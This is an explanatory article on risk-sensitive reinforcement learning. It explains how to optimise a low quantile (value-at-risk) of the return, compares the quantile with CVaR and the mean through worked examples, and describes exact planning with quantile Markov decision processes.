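# Optimising low-percentile returns in reinforcement learning

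## What does it mean to optimise a low quantile of the return?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying out actions and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers have applied it to video games, robotic manipulation, news recommendation and inventory management, nearly always to maximise the average total reward. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) points out that the average can be an inadequate measure in healthcare, finance, service systems and safety-critical control, where people also care about how the bad cases turn out. One alternative is to pick a low level, say 10%, and maximise the 10th percentile of the total reward, which the program will reach or beat in at least nine runs out of ten.

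*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) gives three practical examples of using a quantile as a criterion. A physician might choose a drug regime for a risk-averse patient by the 0.10 quantile of health improvement. A cloud provider might tune its service at the 0.01 quantile to satisfy 99% of customers. The 1996 amendment to the Basel bank-capital accord used a quantile to set the capital that banks must hold against market risk.

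### Returns and their average

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state and the program, known as the agent, picks an action. The environment then moves at random to a new state and produces a reward. The process is called "Markov" because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward.

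*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi and Khodadadian, 2026) gives a small example. A seller sees an offer between 0 and 24 and either accepts it, which ends the process, or rejects it and waits for a new one, with all 25 values equally likely. The seller has at most ten decisions and gets nothing if there is no sale. The state is the current offer and the number of decisions left, and the actions are "stop" and "continue". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "accept 16 or more, and accept any offer at the last decision". An episode is one run from the first offer to the end.

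The return is the total reward of an episode. Many formulations discount later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), $\gamma$ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. In problems with a fixed, known length, $\gamma$ can be 1, and the seller's return is then the accepted price.

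Run the same policy twice and the returns will usually differ, because the offers differ. The probabilities of the different returns that one fixed policy can produce make up its return distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning boils this distribution down to its mean and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest one:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[G^\pi]$$

An agent that maximises only the expected return is risk-neutral. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued for modelling the whole distribution of returns. They noted that earlier work had used the distribution only for specific purposes, such as risk-aware behaviour.

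There are two standard ways to maximise the average. One works through values. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest average return obtainable from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \big\}$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward $R(s,a)$ of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state $s'$. The seller can solve this backwards. On the last try any offer beats nothing, so the last offer is worth 12 on average before it is seen. One decision earlier, the seller should therefore take anything above 12. The average of "the offer or 12, whichever is larger" is 15.12, so one decision before that the seller should hold out for 16, and so on back to the start. The seller never has to look more than one step ahead, because a single number, such as 15.12, sums up everything that may happen later.

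The other way, the policy gradient, adjusts the policy directly. Suppose the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Then the direction in which to change $\theta$ so as to raise the average return is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

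Each term in the sum is the change in the parameters that would make the action taken at step $t$ more probable, and the return $G$ scales that change. So the agent plays an episode, makes its actions more likely if the return was positive and less likely if it was negative, and repeats. Murphy warns that estimates of this kind can have very high variance. They are convenient because they don't require the environment's transition probabilities, and because even a single episode gives an estimate that is right on average.

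Neither recipe works for quantiles without modification, because the quantile of a sum of rewards is not the sum of their quantiles, and a single episode does not give an unbiased estimate of a quantile's gradient.

### Quantile, value-at-risk and CVaR

For a level α between 0 and 1, the α-quantile of a return $R$ is the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least α:

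$$q_\alpha(R) = \inf\{x : P(R \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

The 0.5-quantile is the median and the 0.1-quantile is the 10th percentile. In finance, the same quantity is called value-at-risk (VaR). The quantile objective is to find the policy $\pi$ with the largest $q_\alpha(R^\pi)$, where $R^\pi$ is the return of the whole episode and the quantile is evaluated from the start of the episode. Small values of α favour cautious policies, while a level such as 0.9 would favour policies with a chance of a very high return.

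Conditional value-at-risk, CVaR, is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes. It goes below the quantile and averages what lies there.

Suppose policy A returns 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while policy B returns 70 with probability 0.95 and 40 otherwise.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 80 | 68.5 |
| 10th percentile (VaR at 0.1) | 0 | 70 |
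| CVaR at 0.1 | 0 | 55 |

The means are probability-weighted sums of the returns. The 10th percentile is the lowest return at which the cumulative probability reaches at least 0.1. In A, the lowest return is 0 and has probability 0.2, so the 10th percentile is 0. In B, the lowest return, 40, has a probability of only 0.05, and including the next return, 70, brings the total above 0.1, so the 10th percentile is 70. CVaR is the average return over the worst tenth of cases. In A, these returns are all 0, so CVaR is 0. In B, half are 40 and half are 70, so CVaR is 55.

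That last step is easy to get wrong. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write CVaR as the average of the returns that are no higher than the VaR. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives the same formula but restricts it to continuous distributions, and the restriction matters: every return of policy B is at or below 70, so the formula would yield B's overall mean of 68.5. A version that also works for lumpy distributions appears in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025):

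$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \sup_\eta \Big\{ \eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - R,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

Here we subtract from each threshold η the average shortfall below it, divided by α, and take the largest result. For B the best threshold is 70. The return falls short of it by 30 with probability 0.05, so the average shortfall is 1.5. Dividing by α = 0.1 gives 15, and 70 − 15 is again 55. CVaR never exceeds the VaR at the same level, and it approaches the mean as α approaches 1.

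So B wins on both tail measures and A wins on the mean, but the tail results depend heavily on the choice of α. The quantile of A is 0 for every level up to 0.2 and 100 for every level above it, so a decision-maker using the 15th percentile picks B and one using the 25th picks A. Under CVaR, the choice doesn't switch to A until a level of about 0.62, because A's zeros still lower its tail average at levels where its quantile is already 100. The two measures also treat returns below the chosen level differently. B's 10th percentile would stay at 70 however low the 40 fell, while its CVaR would fall too.

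A low quantile changes less abruptly when the return distribution is smooth. *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Jiang, Hu and Peng, 2023) compares two portfolios whose returns are normally distributed with the same mean but different standard deviations. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution is about 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so it is lower for the portfolio with the larger standard deviation. The owner of that portfolio needs more capital in reserve to be 90% sure of avoiding bankruptcy.

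Notation varies enough between papers to confuse a reader who compares their numbers. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) defines VaR as the upper quantile, the largest value that the return falls below with probability at most α. For policy A at exactly α = 0.2, this gives 100, while the definition above gives 0. The two definitions agree at α = 0.1. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses α to label the (1−α)-quantile, so the 10th percentile corresponds to α = 0.9.

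### When the average is the right target

A can still be a reasonable choice for someone who runs the policy many times and cares only about the total return. That person should look at the distribution of the total, where good episodes largely offset bad ones. Over ten independent episodes, the 10th percentile of the total is 600 for A and 670 for B, so B is still slightly better. Over a hundred, it is 7,500 for A and 6,760 for B. A warehouse operator who restocks every day is roughly in the hundred-episode situation, but for a patient who goes through one course of treatment, the relevant distribution is that of a single episode.

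The average is also good enough where chance has little effect on the return. Jiang and colleagues observe that in robot control and board games, the showcases of reinforcement learning, a well-trained policy often produces nearly the same return every time. The mean and the 10th percentile are then almost equal. In inventory management, by contrast, demand and delivery times are random whatever the policy does, and even the policy with the best average can leave costs very uncertain.

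Changing the rewards while still maximising the average, for instance by penalising failures more heavily, can make an agent more cautious, but no fixed rescoring of returns reproduces the ranking by a quantile. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which Murphy quotes, might suggest otherwise. It holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of some reward signal, though Murphy comments that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Policies A and B show why rescoring fails. Suppose that a lottery comes first: with probability 0.6 the episode ends at once with a return of 200, and otherwise the chosen policy runs as before. Under A the return of 0 now has probability 0.08, which is below 0.1, so the 10th percentile rises to 100. Under B it is still 70, so adding the same lottery to both policies has reversed their ranking. This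 could not happen if the agent maximised the average of fixed scores for each return, because the lottery would add the same amount to both policies' averages and shrink the difference between them without changing its sign.

A designer who already knew the best 10th percentile that any policy can attain could get round this by giving the agent a reward of 1 for every episode whose return reached it and 0 otherwise. Maximising the average of that reward would then produce a policy that attains that percentile. This is only a partial solution, because finding the percentile is most of the problem.

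### Three sources of variation

People call a trained system "unreliable" for largely unrelated reasons, and a low-quantile objective helps with only some of them.

The first reason is chance within an episode. Policy A fails one time in five even if the policy never changes and everyone knows the odds exactly. Li and colleagues call this inherent uncertainty, and more data does not reduce it.

Uncertainty about the environment is different from randomness in the return. Suppose that A's success rate of 0.8 is an estimate and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Then A's average return could be between 70 and 90, and more data would help narrow this range. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore distinguishes the distribution of returns in a given environment from the distribution of average returns across the environments that might be the true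 one.

Returns can also vary between training runs, because the same algorithm in the same environment can produce different policies depending on the seed, the random starting point of training. An algorithm might produce policy B on four seeds and, on a fifth, a policy that returns exactly 10 every time. The fifth policy's return doesn't vary between episodes, but someone training with the algorithm can't know in advance which policy they will get. Chan and colleagues therefore measure variation across training runs separately from variation across rollouts, which are episodes run with one fixed policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) does the same, using the spread between runs to measure training reliability and CVaR across rollouts to measure risk.

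The basic quantile objective accounts for randomness within an episode. It takes the environment's probabilities as given and ranks policies by the return distributions they produce under those probabilities. If the probabilities are wrong, a 10th-percentile return of 70 computed from them is wrong too. An algorithm trained to reach 70 may also succeed with one random seed but not another.

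## When does a low-quantile objective prevent bad failures, and when does it permit them?

Even when the probabilities are right, a high 10th percentile does not limit how bad the worst tenth of episodes can be. Whether the objective protects against a failure depends mainly on how likely that failure is compared with the quantile level α.

### What the policy gives up, and what it gets

If the return has finitely many possible values, the α-quantile is at least $x$ exactly when

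$$P(R < x) < \alpha$$

Maximising the α-quantile means finding the highest return threshold that some policy falls below with probability less than α. How far a good episode exceeds the threshold makes no difference, so a policy can raise its quantile by giving up very high returns to reach the threshold more often.

The seller who sees up to ten offers between 0 and 24 maximises the average price by holding out for 21 at first and lowering the demand as offers run out. This earns 21.0 on average, and the 10th percentile of the price is 18. To maximise the 10th percentile, the seller can accept the first offer of 19 or more, and any offer at the last decision. Ten offers include at least one of 19 or more with probability $1 - 0.76^{10}$, about 94%, so the 10th percentile rises to 19. No policy can raise it to 20, because the chance of seeing an offer that high is only 89%. The average drops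 to 20.7, because the seller now accepts an early 19 instead of waiting for a better offer.

Suppose nine offers have gone by and the last one is 10. A seller who wants the highest average return takes it. Whether the seller takes the 10 or gets nothing doesn't affect the 10th percentile, because the chance of never seeing a 19 is only 6%. When Alipour-Vaezi and Khodadadian trained a neural network on a version of this problem at the 0.1 level, the policy they display turned down last-round offers of 1 to 9. The exact 10th-percentile objective need not penalise these refusals, although the researchers treat them as a sign that the network only approximates the best policy.

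The objective makes common failures rarer. Policy A fails one time in five, and its 10th percentile will stay at 0 until its failure rate falls below 10%. The objective gives no incentive to reduce failures further, because going from 9% to 1% would leave the 10th percentile at 100.

### Policy C

Policy C returns 75 with probability 0.92 and −1000 with probability 0.08. Its 10th percentile is 75, because the −1000 return has a probability below 0.1. Policy B never returns less than 40 and has a 10th percentile of 70. Optimising the 10th percentile therefore selects C over B, although C's mean is −11 and B's is 68.5, and it would still select C if the −1000 were −1,000,000. In C's worst tenth of episodes, four-fifths return −1000 and the rest return 75, so its CVaR at 0.1 is −785, compared with 55 for B.

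An optimiser can arrive at something like C by accepting more severe failures in exchange for a slightly better ordinary return. For example, skipping maintenance saves a little money in most years but occasionally wrecks the machine.

How much this matters depends on which return distributions the available policies can produce. If they are all normal, CVaR at 0.1 lies about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, not far below the 10th percentile at 1.28. Reducing the spread raises both, and there is no separate cluster of extreme losses below the 10th percentile. The danger comes from environments with rare, large losses far below the usual returns, which are often the environments where people want a risk-averse objective.

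### Why VaR is not a coherent risk measure

In finance, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. Write ρ(L) for the risk of a loss L. Adding a certain loss of 10 should raise the risk by 10 (translation invariance). A position that never loses more than another should not count as riskier (monotonicity), and doubling a position should double its risk (positive homogeneity). The fourth property, subadditivity, is that putting two positions together never creates extra risk:

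$$\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2)$$

A measure with all four properties is coherent. VaR has the first three but can violate subadditivity.

Two independent episodes of policy C show that the 10th percentile can violate subadditivity. In terms of returns, subadditivity requires the 10th percentile of the total to be at least the sum of the separate 10th percentiles, here 75 + 75 = 150. But the chance that at least one of the two episodes ends in disaster is $1 - 0.92^2$, about 15%, which is above 10%. The 10th percentile of the total is therefore 75 − 1000 = −925. An operator who approves two machines because each has a 10th percentile of 75 still knows almost nothing about how low their combined return could fall.

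*Risk Measures, Risk Aggregation and Capital Allocation* (Haugh, 2016) gives an example in which choosing by the 5th percentile of returns leads to a bad choice. A bond costs 100 and pays 105 after a year, but with probability 2% it defaults and pays nothing. One investor buys 100 units of a single bond, and another buys one unit each of 100 independent bonds. Both have an expected gain of 290. At the 5th percentile, the concentrated portfolio gains 500, because its 2% chance of default is below 5%. The diversified portfolio loses 25, because the chance of five or more defaults among 100 bonds is slightly above 5%. The 5th percentile therefore ranks the portfolio that can lose all 10,000 from a single default above the diversified one, which Haugh calls "clearly nonsensical".

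CVaR is coherent, so it is subadditive. Given 1,000 equally likely scenarios, the 100 with the worst combined return for two positions may not be the worst 100 for either position separately, so each position does at least as well on average in them as in its own worst 100. The combined CVaR is therefore never below the sum of the separate ones. For two episodes of C, the combined CVaR is about −994, while the sum is −1570.

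Haugh proves that VaR is subadditive for combinations of risks with a joint elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal. Continuous distributions alone don't guarantee subadditivity. In another of Haugh's examples, two assets have standard normal returns, except that each has a 0.9% chance of a sudden drop of 10. At the 1% level, each asset has a VaR of 3.1, expressed as a loss, but the two together have a VaR of 9.8, which is more than the sum of 6.2.

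### How a VaR limit can deepen the worst losses

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied how a rational investor behaves under a VaR limit. The investor trades continuously and maximises the expected utility of wealth at a fixed date, while keeping the probability that this wealth falls below a chosen floor to at most α.

Under the best plan, an investor in good markets behaves much like one without a limit. In moderately bad markets, the investor holds enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor holds no protection, because payouts in a crash are the most expensive to buy in advance. Paying for protection in the moderate cases also leaves the investor poorer in a crash than they would be without the limit. Which outcomes go unprotected depends only on α and market prices,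 so even a very risk-averse investor leaves the same ones unprotected.

In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, with the floor at 90% of initial wealth, investors with a VaR limit lost only 1% to 10% more in the worst markets than investors with no limit. But in many realistic settings they lost two to ten times as much in those markets as investors with a cap on the expected size of their losses, though the two were nearly equal for fairly risk-averse investors over three months. A VaR limit therefore mostly fails to reduce the worst losses, and makes them slightly larger. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that adding sudden price jumps to the model pushes the investor towards full protection, which eases the problem.

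This investor still gets some utility from every dollar held in a crash. An agent that maximises only a quantile does not, so in the same market it would hold nothing in the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of α, and spend its whole budget on the others.

### Reasons to use a quantile anyway

Every return distribution has quantiles, but its mean and CVaR may not exist if extreme returns are likely enough. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) mentions this as a practical problem in insurance, finance and income studies.

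Quantiles are also robust to outliers. If a faulty sensor logs the return of one episode in a thousand as −1,000,000, the 10th percentile hardly moves, while the mean drops by about 1,000 and CVaR at 0.1 by about 10,000. But the same insensitivity means the objective doesn't rule out policy C, so it helps only if the extreme values are errors or don't matter.

A quantile's most practical advantage is that it is easy to state and check. To test the claim that a policy's 10th percentile is 70, one can run the policy 100 times and count the returns below 70. If the claim is true, the chance of counting 20 or more is at most about 0.2%. In its newer market-risk rules, the Basel Committee replaced VaR, which is a quantile, with CVaR, under the name "expected shortfall". But it kept VaR for credit value adjustment, which covers the risk that a trading partner's credit deteriorates. Hau and colleagues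 attribute this to VaR's advantages in testing against past data.

Rostek also gave the criterion an axiomatic foundation: five conditions that a person's choices meet exactly when the person chooses as if ranking every option by the same quantile of its outcomes. Two are standard requirements of consistent ranking, and two concern how the person judges probabilities. The distinctive condition, pivotal monotonicity, is that each option has a pivotal event and only the outcome in that event matters. The other outcomes can change freely as long as the better ones don't fall below the pivotal outcome and the worse ones don't rise above it. For policy B at the 0.1 level, the pivotal event is getting 70.

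A low-quantile objective depends only on the order of outcomes, not the distances between them, so any strictly increasing rescaling of the whole episode's return leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This helps a designer who knows that a crash is worse than a delay but can't say how much worse. Rescaling each step's reward separately can change the ranking, because it can change the order of the totals. Rostek cites a result by Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only criteria that use just the order of outcomes and never rank one option below another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given outcome.

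The axioms show that quantile maximisation is consistent, but they don't show that it is wise. Someone who accepts small risks but wants the size of the possible loss to count has to reject pivotal monotonicity. In reply to the criticism by Artzner and colleagues, Rostek argues that subadditivity reflects a taste for diversification, which quantile maximisers don't have. They care about the chance of ending up below some outcome, and a lower α means more aversion to that risk. Rostek concludes that the criterion should not be used where the spread of outcomes is a concern. The spread is usually a concern when a return of −1000 is possible.

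A simple model in a study of US Medicare drug insurance shows the same behaviour. If insurers offer full cover at a fair price, anyone with an ordinary risk-averse utility function buys it. Quantile maximisers insure against a typical outcome, and some buy no insurance. Among them, only those who maximise the worst case take full cover.

### CVaR and the worst case

CVaR at level α is the average of all the quantiles up to α (Luo and Delage, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, 2026). It never exceeds VaR at the same level, so a policy with a CVaR of 55 at level 0.1 has a 10th percentile of at least 55. Compromises between the two include the lower-buffered quantile, which averages only the quantiles just below α.

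As α goes to 0, maximising the α-quantile becomes maximising the worst case. Rostek repeats the common criticism that a person who consistently maximised the worst case would never invest or drive a car.

| Criterion | Policy B | Policy C | What has no effect on it | What an estimate needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 70 | 75 | How far returns lie above or below it | Enough episodes to locate the 10% point |
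| CVaR at 0.1 | 55 | −785 | The size of returns above the 10th percentile | Enough bad episodes to average their size, and a finite average |
| Worst case | 40 | −1000 | All probabilities, and every better return | Knowledge of the worst possible return |

Rare failures make both CVaR and the worst case hard to estimate from rollouts. Suppose a policy returns −100,000 once in a thousand episodes. This lowers its CVaR at 0.1 by about 1,000, but 1,000 test episodes have a 37% chance of containing no such failure. Both estimates would then miss it. A designer who knows the machine may be able to identify its worst outcome without sampling, but estimating CVaR also requires the probability of that outcome.

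The 10th percentile doesn't depend on how bad the failures are, but it is hard to estimate reliably when their probability is close to α. Policy C fails in eight of every 100 episodes on average. In about 28% of 100-episode tests, it fails ten or more times, and the estimated 10th percentile then drops from 75 to −1000.

CVaR is also awkward to train on. Luo and Delage point out that the usual policy-gradient method for CVaR uses only the worst α share of episodes, so at α = 0.1 it discards 90% of the data. The agent therefore learns nothing from episodes that went well, which they call "blindness to success". If the worst episodes all have the same return, as they do under policy A, the estimated gradient is zero and learning stops. The simplest policy gradients for a quantile also use only a share α of the episodes, so this is no reason to prefer VaR as such.

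### When the return is 0 or 1

Many tasks have only two outcomes, success and failure. Suppose the return is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$q_\alpha(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \le 1 - \alpha \\ 1 & \text{if } p > 1 - \alpha \end{cases}$$

If each episode returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the 10th percentile return is 0 for every success rate up to 90% and 1 for every rate above it. Improving the success rate from 20% to 80%, or from 91% to 99%, therefore doesn't change the objective.

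Alipour-Vaezi and Khodadadian encountered this in FrozenLake, a small test problem in which an agent crosses a slippery 4×4 grid. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 if it falls into a hole or runs out of time. They compared their neural-network method with a method that learns a model of the environment and with two standard policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and TRPO. After 5,000 episodes of training at the 0.1 level, the neural-network agent reached the goal in about 63% of recent episodes, PPO in slightly over half, and TRPO almost never. Yet all the methods scored perfectly on the 10th percentile of return, because no policy could raise it above 0.

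The comparison was more informative at the 0.5 level. Each method's shortfall is the gap between the best possible median return and the median return of its current policy, summed over the 5,000 episodes. It was about 10 for the model-based method, 400 for the neural-network method, 3,313 for PPO and 5,000 for TRPO, whose median return never left 0. But this total also stops growing once the success rate passes 50%, so although the neural-network method's shortfall hardly grew after the first 1,000 episodes, its policy was not necessarily the best attainable by then.

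With two outcomes, the remedy is to maximise the average return, which is the success rate $p$. A policy with the highest success rate is also optimal at every quantile level. CVaR is only a partial improvement, because it equals $1 - (1-p)/\alpha$ when the failure rate is below α and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, it rises as the success rate goes from 91% to 99% but stays at 0 from 20% to 80%.

### Choosing α

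The level α is the share of episodes the decision-maker will allow to fall below the guaranteed return. If one bad episode in a hundred is acceptable, α should be 0.01. It should also be no higher than the probability of any disaster the objective is meant to avoid. At α = 0.08 or lower, policy C's quantile is −1000 and the optimiser chooses B.

The acceptable failure rate often covers a longer period than one episode. At a quantile level of 0.1, the chance that at least one of 20 independent episodes returns less than the 10th percentile can be as high as 88%. Someone who runs 100 episodes a year and accepts a 5% chance of at least one failure that year needs a level of about 0.05/100 = 0.0005 per episode.

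Checking such small levels takes many episodes. Seeing ten returns in the tail takes 10/α episodes on average, so a level of α = 0.0005 requires about 20,000. A designer who cannot run that many has to rely on a model of the environment for the rare cases or accept a weaker guarantee.

Sometimes people know which return would be a disaster, such as a loss that would bankrupt a firm, but have no failure rate in mind. Then it makes more sense to fix that return as a threshold and maximise the probability of staying above it, an approach that *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty* (1988) analyses alongside quantile maximisation. This avoids choosing α but, like quantile maximisation, ignores how far below the threshold a bad outcome falls.

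Lowering α reduces the range of disasters that the objective leaves out, but some are always left out. Hofert and McNeil (2015) proved in *Subadditivity of value-at-risk for bernoulli random variables* that VaR becomes subadditive for a given bond portfolio at a strict enough level, but that some bond portfolio violates subadditivity at any level. Policy C can be adapted in the same way. At α = 0.01, a loss of 1000 with probability 0.009 has no effect on the quantile.

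## Why can a quantile not be optimised one step at a time, and how is it planned exactly?

The seller who maximises the average price can plan backwards because one number per state is enough. One number per state is not enough for a quantile, because how much risk the agent should take from a state onwards depends on how well the episode has gone so far.

### A coin and a gamble

In this example, an episode has two steps and α is 0.25. In the first step, a fair coin flip determines whether the reward is 0 or 10. Both results lead to the same state, where the agent can take a certain reward of 5 or gamble. The gamble gives a reward of 12 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise.

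| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | 0.25-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 5 | 5 (50%), 15 (50%) | 10 | 5 |
| Always gamble | 0 (20%), 10 (20%), 12 (30%), 22 (30%) | 12.2 | 10 |
| Gamble only after the coin pays 10 | 5 (50%), 10 (20%), 22 (30%) | 11.1 | 5 |
| Gamble only after the coin pays 0 | 0 (20%), 12 (30%), 15 (50%) | 11.1 | 12 |

The best policy gambles only after the coin gives 0. Taking the sure 5 there would end half of all episodes at 5, while gambling leaves only 20% of episodes below 12, which is within the allowed 25%. After a 10, taking the sure 5 guarantees a return of 15. Gambling there as well would leave another 20% of episodes at 10 and raise the share below 12 to 40%.

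So the best action in the same state depends on what the coin paid. A policy that ignores the coin can't get above 10, even if it picks its action at random. In *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, Hau and colleagues warn that all the optimal policies for a quantile may depend on the history, so a search over policies that use only the current state can miss them all. An agent that maximises the average can ignore the coin, because the gamble is worth 7.2 on average, which beats 5 whatever the coin paid.

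The best policy for the 0.25-quantile achieves a higher quantile than the safe policy, but it returns 0 in a fifth of episodes, while the safe policy never returns less than 5.

### Taking the quantile at every step

An obvious shortcut is to keep the backward recipe and replace each average with a quantile. This gives a nested objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \rho_\alpha\big[r_1 + \rho_\alpha(r_2 + \dots + \rho_\alpha(r_T))\big]$$

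Here $\rho_\alpha$ is the α-quantile given the state at that step. The static objective instead takes a single quantile of the whole sum.

In the coin example, the gamble alone has a 0.25-quantile of 0, so the nested method takes the sure 5 after either coin. The resulting policy has a 0.25-quantile of 5, although 12 is possible. Changing the level used in the nested method doesn't produce the policy that reaches 12, because the method always takes the sure 5 at levels up to 0.4 and always gambles at higher levels.

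The nested value can also be too low or too high as an estimate of the quantile of the whole episode's return. For ten tosses of the coin, the 0.25-quantile of each payment is 0, so the nested value is 0, but the 0.25-quantile of the total is 40. If each of ten steps instead pays like policy C, usually 75 and occasionally −1000, the nested value at α = 0.1 is 750. But two or more losses occur with probability 19%, and the 10th percentile of the total is −1400.

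### The quantile Markov decision process

Li and colleagues solve the static problem exactly by adding the current quantile level to the state. Let $v_t(s, \alpha)$ be the highest $\alpha$-quantile of the remaining reward that any policy can achieve from state $s$ at step $t$. They compute $v_t$ for every level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, working backwards from the end.

For the α-quantile to reach a return $x$, the probability of ending below $x$ has to stay under α. That probability is an average over what can happen next:

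$$P(R < x) = \sum_i p_i \, P(R < x \mid \text{outcome } i)$$

So α works like an allowance for failure that the planner can divide among the outcomes of an action. It can let the agent fail often after one outcome if the agent fails rarely after the others. Suppose that outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, pays $r_i$ and leads to state $s_i$, and give it the level $q_i$. Then the recursion is

$$v_t(s,\alpha) = \max_a \; \max_{q} \; \min_{i:\, q_i \neq 1} \big\{ r_i + v_{t+1}(s_i, q_i) \big\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i q_i \le \alpha$$

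We take the minimum because the agent can only guarantee a return that every outcome supports at its own level $q_i$. An outcome with $q_i = 1$ is left out of the minimum because the plan already counts it as a miss.

A greedy algorithm solves the inner problem. It starts with every $q_i$ at 0 and finds the outcome with the lowest guaranteed value, since that outcome sets the minimum. It raises that outcome's $q_i$ until the guaranteed value improves, then repeats until the allowance runs out.

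In the coin example, the planner begins with the last step. At levels up to 0.4 the sure 5 is best and $v = 5$. Above 0.4 the gamble is best and $v = 12$. The planner then moves back to the coin, whose two results each have probability 0.5:

1. With both levels at 0, the bad coin guarantees 0 + 5 = 5 and the good coin 10 + 5 = 15. The bad coin is the bottleneck.
2. Raising the bad coin's level to 0.4 uses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the allowance. Just beyond that point its value jumps from 5 to 12.
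3. The bad coin is still the bottleneck, at 12 against 15, so it also gets the remaining 0.05. Its level ends at 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and the good coin's level stays at 0.

The best 0.25-quantile is therefore 12. When the agent plays, it starts at level 0.25, sees the coin result, and moves to the level the planner assigned to that result. After bad luck the level rises to 0.5, and the agent gambles. After good luck it falls to 0, where only the worst case counts, so the agent takes the sure 5. The agent needs to remember only its current level, not the rest of the past.

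If the algorithm runs until the allowance reaches 1, it produces the best quantile for every α in the same pass: 5 for α up to 0.2, 12 up to 0.5, 15 up to 0.7 and 22 above that. No single policy achieves all of these, because a 0.1-quantile of 5 requires taking the sure 5 after a bad coin, while a 0.25-quantile of 12 requires taking the gamble.

Li and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the next state reveals the reward, which is not true of the coin. Treating the two coin results as separate outcomes solves this problem. Li and colleagues also give a general procedure that combines the reward distribution with the distribution of the later return.

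The constraint also has a smaller problem. At exactly α = 0.5, ignoring the bad coin completely brings the weighted sum to 0.5, which the weak inequality allows, so the planner obtains 15. But at least half of all episodes return 12 or less whatever the agent does, so the 0.5-quantile can't exceed 12. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by requiring the weighted sum to be strictly less than α. The weak inequality is right for the upper quantile, the other common definition. Li and colleagues' greedy algorithm already assigns 12 to level 0.5, so the error is in the formula, not the algorithm. At α = 0.25 the correction doesn't change the agent's choices. The level after a bad coin now has to stay just below 0.5, but any level above 0.4 leads to the same gamble.

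After a written-off outcome, the agent continues at level 1. The 1-quantile is the best possible return, so the agent pursues the highest return available, however unlikely. Any other behaviour would serve the original objective equally well because the target is already out of reach, so a sensible implementation would switch to maximising the average return.

### What exact planning costs

If rewards are integers between −R and R, Li and colleagues put the running time at

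$$O\big(A S T \cdot \max(RT,\, S)\big)$$

for $A$ actions, $S$ states and $T$ steps. The total reward can take only on the order of $RT$ different values, so each value function is a staircase with at most about that many steps. The planner runs the greedy algorithm once for every action, state and time. When $S$ is larger than $RT$, the bound equals the usual cost of planning for the average.

The bound seems too low when an action can lead to many states. Each possible next state has its own staircase, and the greedy algorithm may have to climb all of them, taking up to $S \cdot RT$ steps. In Li and colleagues' timing experiments, a player on a chain of positions could move only to a neighbouring one, so there were few staircases to climb. The running time grew with the square of the horizon and in proportion to the number of states.

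The running time also depends on the size of the rewards. For example, counting money in cents instead of dollars makes $R$ a hundred times larger. Because the running time grows with the numbers themselves rather than their number of digits, the method doesn't contradict the PP-hardness of the general problem. With rewards that aren't integers, the number of steps in a staircase can grow exponentially as the planner works backwards. Li and colleagues suggest either scaling and rounding the rewards or storing the values only at evenly spaced levels, such as every 0.0001.

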